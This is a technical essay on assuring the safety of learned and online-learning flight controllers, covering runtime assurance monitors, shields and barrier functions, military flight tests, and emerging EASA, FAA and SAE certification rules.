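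Five of the failures occurred in the first ten trials, when the controller learned in separate phases and then stopped. After the team switched to continuous learning, 2 of 26 trials failed. Those were the only two in which the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was running. When they set the flaps to 40 degrees beforehand, the controller still worked, with slight oscillations. The outcome at the same flap position therefore depended on how the aircraft had reached it. The tests covered one axis at a time and did not include engine failures or an assessment in turbulence, although unexpected faults are the main reason for wanting such a controller.

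Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, let a small quadrotor relearn its controller during flight. Its top speed on a back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second within about 100 seconds of flying. The system repeats a cycle:

1. The quadrotor flies with the current network while a computer on the ground records its motion.
2. A second network learns the difference between the recorded motion and a simple physical model.
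3. The computer retrains the controller in a simulation that uses the corrected model and starts from recently recorded states.
4. It adjusts a time factor α, which stretches or compresses the planned flight.

The program chooses α to reduce

λ₁ · α + λ₂ · Σ Ψ(predicted tracking error − permitted error),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and Ψ is a penalty that rises steeply once the error exceeds the permitted value. A smaller α means a faster flight. Projection keeps α within fixed limits, but no comparable limit applies to the controller's weights. The penalty also only discourages large errors, so it provides no guarantee against them.

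A single update greatly reduced the quadrotor's tracking error both with clipped propellers and with an extra load of 60 grams, almost a third of its own weight. These are strong results for performance, but the set-up was favourable, with a motion-capture system that measured the quadrotor's position 100 times a second. Ren and colleagues also point out that the second network learns only from stable flight and so learns little about conditions near the limits. The controller approaches those conditions as the flight gets faster.

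Each update takes about nine seconds, during which the quadrotor flies with the previous network, so the experiment in effect uses a series of about a dozen frozen controllers. An engineer could in principle verify each one before it takes over, but the set-based proofs described earlier are far too slow to keep up with the learning.

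## Can unsafe behaviour be blocked while the system runs?

In *runtime assurance*, a *monitor* checks whether each command from a learning controller is safe before it reaches the machine, and a simple *backup controller* takes over if a command is unsafe. Engineers verify only the monitor and the backup, so they can argue that the system is safe without predicting what the learning controller will do. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof gets no harder as the learning controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes.

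### The rule for the cart

The familiar rule u = −0.5x can serve as the cart's backup. From any position within 2 of the centre, it brings the cart to within 1.1. The monitor therefore only has to ensure that the cart is still within 2 of the centre at the next step. Gusts add at most 0.1, so it accepts a learned command u only if

|x + u| ≤ 1.9.

At x = 1.8, a command of +0.3 would take the cart to 2.1 in still air. The monitor blocks it, and the backup issues −0.9 instead.

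The proof has two cases. The cart is at most 1.9 + 0.1 = 2 from the centre after an accepted command, and at most 1.1 from it after a refused one. The cart is within 2 either way, so the same argument applies at every later step.

The proof holds however the learned controller chooses u. The controller may pick commands at random, behave chaotically, keep learning as it runs, or contain the hidden fault that 21 tests missed. The monitor can block an unsafe command caused by that fault even if nobody knows the fault exists. At 0.7315, the faulty network commands +1.5, the monitor calculates 2.2315 and rejects the command, and the backup takes the cart to about 0.37.

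The guarantee depends more heavily on the limit on the gusts with the monitor than with the backup alone. Under the backup alone, the cart withstands gusts of up to 1. With the monitor, a learned command may aim for 1.9, and a gust of 0.11 in the same step then pushes the cart off the safe track. Lowering the threshold from 1.9 to 1.5 would protect against gusts of up to 0.5, but the monitor would also block more commands that are harmless.

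### The point of no return

The cart has no momentum, so every position on the safe track is recoverable. A car driving towards a wall can be past saving long before it hits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the smaller set of states in which the machine can stay within the rules for ever. If the brakes slow the car by at most a, it can stop within a distance d only if its speed v satisfies

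v² ≤ 2 · a · d.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second has to brake 2 metres earlier, because the car travels that far between checks. If the car's speed and distance come from images that are 0.3 seconds old, it needs another 6 metres. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, warns that too long a delay in perception can invalidate a physical safety guarantee.

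Most machines have no such short formula, so engineers can calculate the switching boundary in advance, for instance from reachable sets, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check. A simulation covers only a limited time, so it must end in a condition that the machine can maintain, such as a standstill for a car, a holding circle for an aeroplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A longer simulation gives the learned controller more freedom, but it also gives errors in the model more time to grow.

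### Switch, shield or smallest correction

The cart's rule is an example of the *simplex architecture*, in which a switch connects either the learned controller or the backup to the machine. It requires a verified backup, a known region in which that backup works, and a monitor that switches to the backup before the machine leaves that region. Switching can be abrupt, and if the learned controller keeps issuing dangerous commands, control may jump back and forth between the two, which wears out motors and jolts passengers. A *latched* design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a human operator's approval.

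A *shield*, in its original sense, is a table of permitted commands computed from a finite model, like the transition systems described earlier. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also use the word for other kinds of runtime assurance during training.) A program computes the table as follows:

1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
2. Delete every state in which each available command may lead to an unsafe or deleted state.
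3. Repeat until there is nothing more to delete.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the commands that cannot lead to an unsafe or deleted state.

The cart's eight cells are each 0.5 wide. Suppose the controller can choose between the commands −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In the cell from 1.5 to 2, the command 0 may lead to 2.1, so the shield permits only −1 and −0.5. This blocks 0 even at x = 1.55, where it is harmless. Smaller cells reduce such unnecessary blocking but require more computation. The model must also contain every step that the real machine can take.

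Shields can enforce rules about events as well as positions. In an example by Manganaris and colleagues, a robot must never enter an occupied conference room. A program can translate such a rule into an automaton, whose state then becomes part of the finite model.

A *control barrier function* h is at least zero in the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. (The stochastic barrier functions described earlier work the other way round and are high where the danger is high.) The filter issues the command closest to the learned one that does not let h fall too fast. For the cart, with h(x) = 2 − |x|, the condition is

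h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x) for every permitted gust, with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 1, this is the monitor's rule, |x + u| ≤ 1.9. A smaller γ makes the filter slow the cart earlier as it approaches the edge.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, planned such a filter for a learned controller that flies an aircraft in formation. The filter chooses the command u that minimises ‖u − u_learned‖² while meeting one barrier condition for each hazard. Every state in the safe set must have at least one available command that meets all the conditions. If the cart's motor could move it only 0.05 per step, no command at x = 2 could hold it against a gust of 0.1, and the filter would have no solution. The usual version also needs a plant equation in which the command appears linearly, and assumes that the filter acts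 continuously. A step-by-step version can help when the filter has to run less often, according to *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024).

| Variant | Replacement for +0.3 at x = 1.8 | Next position | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | −0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | A verified backup |
| Shield with eight cells | −0.5 (nearest permitted command) | 1.2 to 1.4 | A finite model with every real step |
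| Barrier function, γ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.7 to 1.9 | A safe command in every safe state |
| Barrier function, γ = 1 | +0.1 | 1.8 to 2.0 | A safe command in every safe state |

The smallest correction interferes least with the learned controller but leaves the cart closest to the edge, where its safety depends most on the assumed gust limit.

### An automatic pull-up for fighter pilots

In the system with the longest service record, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the unverified controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS compares a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

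In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS took over. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. These counts depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

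The U.S. Air Force also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure on 103 test flights, which ended in 2010. By the formula for clean test runs, the failure rate is at most about 0.18% per pull-up at 95% confidence, provided that the tests were independent and resembled service.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. They had reason to, because pilots might switch off a system that interfered, and one pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would count as a nuisance. The resulting criterion is that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it would be too late to avoid a crash. It also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low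 speed, and after a fault in a subsystem it relies on, so it offers no protection in those situations.

This record is good evidence that automatic intervention can work when the backup is simple and the hazard is mapped. It is weaker evidence that intervention would work with learned controllers, which may get into dangerous situations in ways that pilots do not.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

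The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that no test had been riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

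Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes 21 test flights leading up to mock dogfights in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of piloted F-16s. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in less than a year. They could hardly have worked that fast if safety had depended on fully verifying every version, so the flights support one of the main arguments for runtime assurance.

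They are less informative about how often the learned controllers needed protection. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but not how often the automatic trips acted. Even if all 21 flights had included a dogfight, no interventions by the pilots would be compatible with an underlying rate of up to 13% of flights.

The school flew the aircraft again in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, in which a learned controller used a real infrared sensor to approach another jet. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school was also testing new safety rules at the same time, which keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. Neither Kohler nor Lockheed Martin gives the number of attempts or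 interventions, so the flights show that the controller can intercept another jet but provide little evidence of how well the protection works.

The last backup on the X-62A is a trained pilot, and aircraft without one need an automatic substitute. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones in which the runtime assurance ran independently of the unverified autopilot and could start an emergency procedure automatically or through a remote pilot. The standards body ASTM International has published a practice for such architectures, F3269, which covers aircraft with functions too complex for conventional verification.

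*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) summarises a study by aircraft manufacturers, suppliers, NASA and the FAA, organised by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI). The group concluded that simplex monitors could keep aircraft with learned components adequately safe if they can detect and stop out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough. This conclusion is the judgement of experienced engineers, not an experimental result, and it depends heavily on the monitors meeting that condition.

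### When the monitor does not know the state

The cart's monitor relies on a measurement of x. If the sensor error is at most E, lowering the threshold to 1.9 − E restores the guarantee. But suppose a learned network estimates the position from camera images and outputs −1.8 when the cart is at 1.8. The monitor then calculates that a learned command of +1.7 would move the cart to −0.1, so it accepts the command, and the cart moves to 3.5. The backup would not help, since it would issue +0.9 and push the cart to 2.7.

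Redman and colleagues consider an aircraft that uses a learned image classifier to avoid obstacles. A monitor cannot use a requirement such as "correct for 93% of images", because it has to judge each image individually. Taking a vote among two or three networks may not help either, because nobody knows how to ensure that their mistakes are independent. Redman and colleagues think it is better to ignore the classifier and check the aircraft's distance from other objects, using the position reports that aircraft broadcast by radio. This check misses objects that don't broadcast, such as birds and cranes.

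A conventional monitor is therefore effective only if conventional sensors can supply the data it needs. They cannot do so for many of the tasks for which engineers want learned perception. For these tasks, the group suggests monitors that compare a network's internal data with a reference model, but it acknowledges that suitable data may be hard to find.

Monitors may also use learning because exact safe sets take too much computation for machines with many state variables. Researchers instead train networks to estimate how safe a state is. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) put a range around this estimate and switch to a learned safe controller when the range suggests danger. This led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold did in two simulated environments. They call their guarantee "soft" because the networks'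 errors can still lead to a violation.

### When the backup does not work

Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway may cause an accident, and a walking robot cannot freeze mid-step. Redman and colleagues say engineers must show that the backup is adequate in every situation they expect, which can make it nearly as hard to design as the function it protects.

Damage to the plant can also defeat the protection, which allows for any learned controller but relies on the plant behaving as modelled. Suppose the cart's motor falls to a quarter of its strength while the cart is at x = 2. The backup is still adequate, since it moves the cart to 1.75. But the monitor accepts a learned command of −0.1 because its model predicts that the cart will move to 1.9. The weak motor moves it only to 1.975, and a gust can then carry it to 2.075. If the damage reverses the motor, the backup itself drives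 the cart off the track.

### What interventions cost

A monitor can keep a machine safe while the machine still fails at its task. For example, the cart whose gain had drifted to 1.97 ran off the track from x = 1 without a monitor. With the monitor, the backup takes over at 1.52 and brings the cart to 0.76. But the gain is now above 2.4 and still rising, so the backup has to take over again two steps later, and the cart never settles. A monitor of the learning process, such as the confidence tool that Jacklin presented, might give a warning earlier.

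Unnecessary interventions are also a problem. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) describe existing switching rules as overly conservative and say that some can in principle still permit violations. They used reinforcement learning to search for better rules and reachability analysis to keep them safe. In simulations with aircraft models, their rules left the experimental controller in charge more of the time than earlier methods did.

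### Faults in the monitor itself

Monitors are simpler than learned controllers, but people still make mistakes in them. For example, a formula in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues activates the backup when h(x) is at least a small number ε, which is true deep inside the safe set and false at the edge. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes the opposite, but a program copied from the formula would turn off the backup at the edge, where it is needed.

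A monitor with correct logic can also act wrongly if its data are bad. A failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers added checks on the hardware and software the system depends on. Redman and colleagues recommend separate sensors, power supplies and computers for the monitor and backup. They also warn that several monitors may raise alarms at once and respond in conflicting ways. For example, one might command a left turn to avoid another aircraft while a second commands a right turn to stay out of closed airspace.

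If the monitor or backup can fail, safety still depends on how the learned controller behaves. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours on average, and the protection fails on 0.18% of them, the highest rate still plausible after 1,670 pull-ups without a failure. An accident then occurs about once in 56,000 hours. For accidents to occur only once in a billion hours, the protection could fail on only one in 10 million dangerous commands, unless the controller issued them less often. This calculation assumes that the controller and the protection fail independently. If they share a camera, the same fog may cause the controller to issue a dangerous command and prevent the monitor from detecting it.

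## What evidence do certification rules accept?

An aircraft maker has to show a regulator that a new controller is safe before it can be used on passenger flights. Current aviation software rules date from when people wrote all the code, and they accept evidence suited to such code. Authorities and standards bodies in Europe and the United States are working on rules for learned components. As of October 2026, these are mostly drafts and proposals, and the most detailed ones exclude controllers that keep learning in service.

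### From a requirement to a line of code

Two standards govern most of this work. ARP4754 covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers the software inside them. Together they lead engineers through roughly these steps:

1. List how each function could fail and how serious the consequences would be.
2. Give the function a *development assurance level*, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).
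3. Write requirements, and refine them until a programmer can write code from them.
4. Trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.
5. Derive tests from the requirements and run them.
6. Measure which parts of the code the tests executed, and account for any that they missed.

A higher level demands more of this work and more independent checking.

If a programmer had written the faulty cart's controller by hand, the code would contain a line such as "if x is between 0.731 and 0.732, command +1.5". Steps 4 and 6 would both expose that line, because it matches no requirement and the 21 tests never execute it. In the trained network, the same fault is a set of weights. The program only multiplies, adds and compares numbers with zero, and the first test executes all of it. Counting active units instead of lines wouldn't expose the fault either,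 because the four extra units that produce the spike are all off at 0.7 and all on at 0.8, where their contributions cancel.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, confirm that a single test can give a neural network 100% coverage. They also find that the network's behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements, and that nobody can trace individual weights to a requirement. They do not object that networks are unrepeatable, and stress that a trained model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". A frozen network can usually pass the same test twice, but it cannot meet the tracing requirement in step 4 as written, and it meets the coverage requirement in step 6 too easily for the result to mean anything.

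All six steps also assume that the software in service is the software that the engineers tested, but a controller that learns online changes after testing.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed general guidance first and will apply it to particular kinds of aircraft and operations later. The guidance centres on *learning assurance*, which means checking the data, the training and the finished model where engineers can't trace the code. The second issue of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) sets objectives for this, although EASA says they are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

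According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. They must also show that the model tolerates small changes and noise in its inputs, behaves acceptably in adverse conditions, and does not degrade when moved from the training computer to the aircraft's computer. Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data already seen.

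A simple bound of this kind, for the share of cases that a model gets wrong, is

true error ≤ observed error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of independent examples, N the number of different networks that training could have produced, and δ the chance that the bound is false. A small network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has N = 2³²⁰⁰⁰. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 5%, the bound adds 105 percentage points to the observed error, so it says nothing. If engineers fix the network first and then measure its error on 10,000 fresh examples, N is 1 and the bound adds only 1.2 points. Sharper theoretical bounds exist, but this shows why independent test data matter so much. EASA's research project MLEAP has investigated practical ways to meet LM-04.

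A generalisation bound and a stability check cover different faults. The faulty cart fails from 0.05% of random starts, so it could satisfy a limit of 1.2%. A stability check might catch the fault, because moving the cart from 0.730 to 0.7315 changes the command from −0.365 to +1.5. But engineers who only try small changes around their 21 test points would miss this spike unless they shifted the start at 0.7 by more than 0.03. To be sure of finding it, they would have to compute bounds on the commands over the whole range.

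Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in items at level A or B. This excludes any flight controller whose failure could destroy the aircraft, however good the evidence for it.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

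Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper came out on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and "advanced automation", in which the responsible person may be far away or absent. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos of Delft University of Technology had pointed out that the existing framework gave applicants no adequate way to show that a reinforcement learning system complies, and the proposed issue begins to fill that gap.

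However, a reinforcement learning controller can learn in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, and the announcement does not mention learning in service. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters, describes EASA's aim as bounded uncertainty instead of complete verification. Applicants would show that each output occurred inside the declared operating domain instead of tracing it to a requirement. This link is much weaker because a fault can occur well inside the domain, as the cart's does.

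### A joint standard that is still a draft

SAE International, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. If both the FAA and EASA recognise it, manufacturers could use the same evidence with both regulators, as they do with DO-178C.

The standard has not been published yet. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. A first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

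The first version covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to level C. The presentation describes the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk. Engineers would use the new standard to specify, train and verify the model, and the existing software and hardware standards to implement it. They would then have to check that the model, once installed in the larger system, still performs as it did after training.

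Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a reservation about this approach because the draft focuses more on how developers build a model than on how the finished model performs. This criticism seems fair for learned controllers, since a team could follow every step carefully and still produce the cart's spike.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is static, from learning AI, and starts with learned AI. AIA, the trade association of American aerospace manufacturers, likewise considers current certification largely suitable for learned AI and expects learning AI to need new regulatory approaches.

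In the first example, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its data, its training and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Although the network was only part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its demands. The case shows that a learned component can be approved under the current rules, but it has little bearing on a network that moves the control surfaces itself.

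In meetings with industry, the FAA has since named six characteristics for which applicants should write requirements and supply evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. All six concern the trained model more than the process that produced it. The agency's position on older methods is less settled. Its roadmap proposes keeping existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, while its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

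### How the rules treat each kind of evidence

The table compares the aviation documents. The entries for EASA and the FAA come from the comparison by Bezzecchi and colleagues, and those for the joint draft also draw on the 2025 presentation. "Not mentioned" means that the method does not appear in these sources, although it may appear in the full documents.

| Evidence | DO-178C | EASA guidance | ARP6983/ED-324 draft | FAA |
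|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable tests | Required, and traced to requirements | Required, on independent data | Required for the model and again after installation | Accepted as part of the Collins evidence |
| Set enclosure | A supplement, DO-333, lets formal proofs replace some tests | Formal analysis under study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though applicants must address sensitivity |
| Probability limits from a model | No credit for predicted software failure rates | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
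| Sampled runs | No credit for estimated software failure rates | Generalisation bounds required | Performance thresholds and accepted errors | Expected error and confidence required |
| Runtime monitors | Can lower the level of the function they monitor | Under study | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The biggest change from DO-178C is in the row for sampled runs. All three newer approaches allow for a component that is sometimes wrong, and two call for a statistical statement of how often. None of the accounts mentions the barrier functions and interval models that bound the probability of failure, so an applicant who relies on them would have to persuade the authority case by case. The FAA's part in the study by Redman and colleagues shows its separate interest in monitors, and ASTM F3269 provides a practice for building them.

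### Road vehicles

Standards for driverless cars put more weight on argument. UL 4600, first published in April 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. It does not prescribe one set of tests for every vehicle. Twenty-one clean runs of the cart would support a claim about those 21 starting points, but an assessor would also want evidence for the rest of the track.

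ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system misreads an unusual vehicle. Developers classify scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They test the known hazards, search for unknown ones, and continue until they can argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion they have justified. The cart's fault is an unknown hazard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including how to manage training data and how to argue that a component is safe enough for its use.

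Under this approach, a test that fails on some runs can still contribute evidence, since the developer may use it to estimate a failure rate. The disadvantage is that the approach relies heavily on the assessor to notice what the argument leaves out. The aviation draft also drew on UL 4600 but kept aviation's fixed objectives and assurance levels.

### Should a learned component have a failure rate?

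Aviation safety analysis combines failure rates. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million, and a major one no more than once in 100,000. Engineers assign failure rates to hardware, which wears out, but not to software, because DO-178C treats a program's assurance level as a measure of care in development and treats the methods for estimating how often a program fails as unreliable. Engineers disagree about whether a learned component should be an exception.

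Those in favour can point out that a learned image classifier makes mistakes even when it works as designed. Suppose an aircraft needs a learned landing aid once in 10,000 flight hours, when its other guidance has failed, and wrong guidance from the aid would be hazardous. The aircraft then meets a target of one hazardous failure in 10 million hours if the aid fails in at most one use in 1,000, which 2,995 runs without a failure can support. Treating the aid as perfect would hide a real risk, while assuming that it always fails would put the result 1,000 times over the target and give no credit for a useful backup. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry representative, Ford, who wants to judge each function by its behaviour and its effect on system safety, whether or not it contains a network.

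The first objection is that a frozen network makes the same mistake every time it receives the same input, whereas a worn bolt breaks at an unpredictable moment. The network's failure rate therefore depends on how often that input occurs. The faulty cart fails once in 2,000 starts if users start it anywhere between −1 and 1, and once in 100 if they start it between 0.7 and 0.8. The landing aid might meet its target in clear weather and miss it badly in fog, which could also be when the other guidance is most likely to fail. Engineers also cannot multiply the failure rates of two identical networks to find the chance that both fail, because both fail on the same input.

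Testing also cannot demonstrate that a system meets the target for catastrophic failures, as the earlier calculation for one failure in a billion hours showed. At 95% confidence, demonstrating the target for hazardous failures takes 30 million failure-free hours. The target for major failures takes about 300,000, which 1,000 aircraft could collect by flying 300 hours each. The joint draft stops at Level C, which normally corresponds to major failures, so its limit is at about the point where statistical evidence from operation becomes impractical to collect.

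The draft's position on measured error rates is mixed. SAE International and EUROCAE equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which suggests that a measured error rate should count as evidence. But the same presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and attributes random failures only to the hardware that runs it. According to the blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's Issue 03, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its assurance level lowered by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

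The stronger case is for accepting a failure rate from tests as evidence, but with strict requirements. The rate should be an upper limit at a stated confidence, not the observed average, and the tests should reproduce the conditions in which the aircraft will depend on the component. Such a rate can support a backup that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 uses, but not a learned controller that must fly the aircraft continuously and fail less than once in a billion hours.
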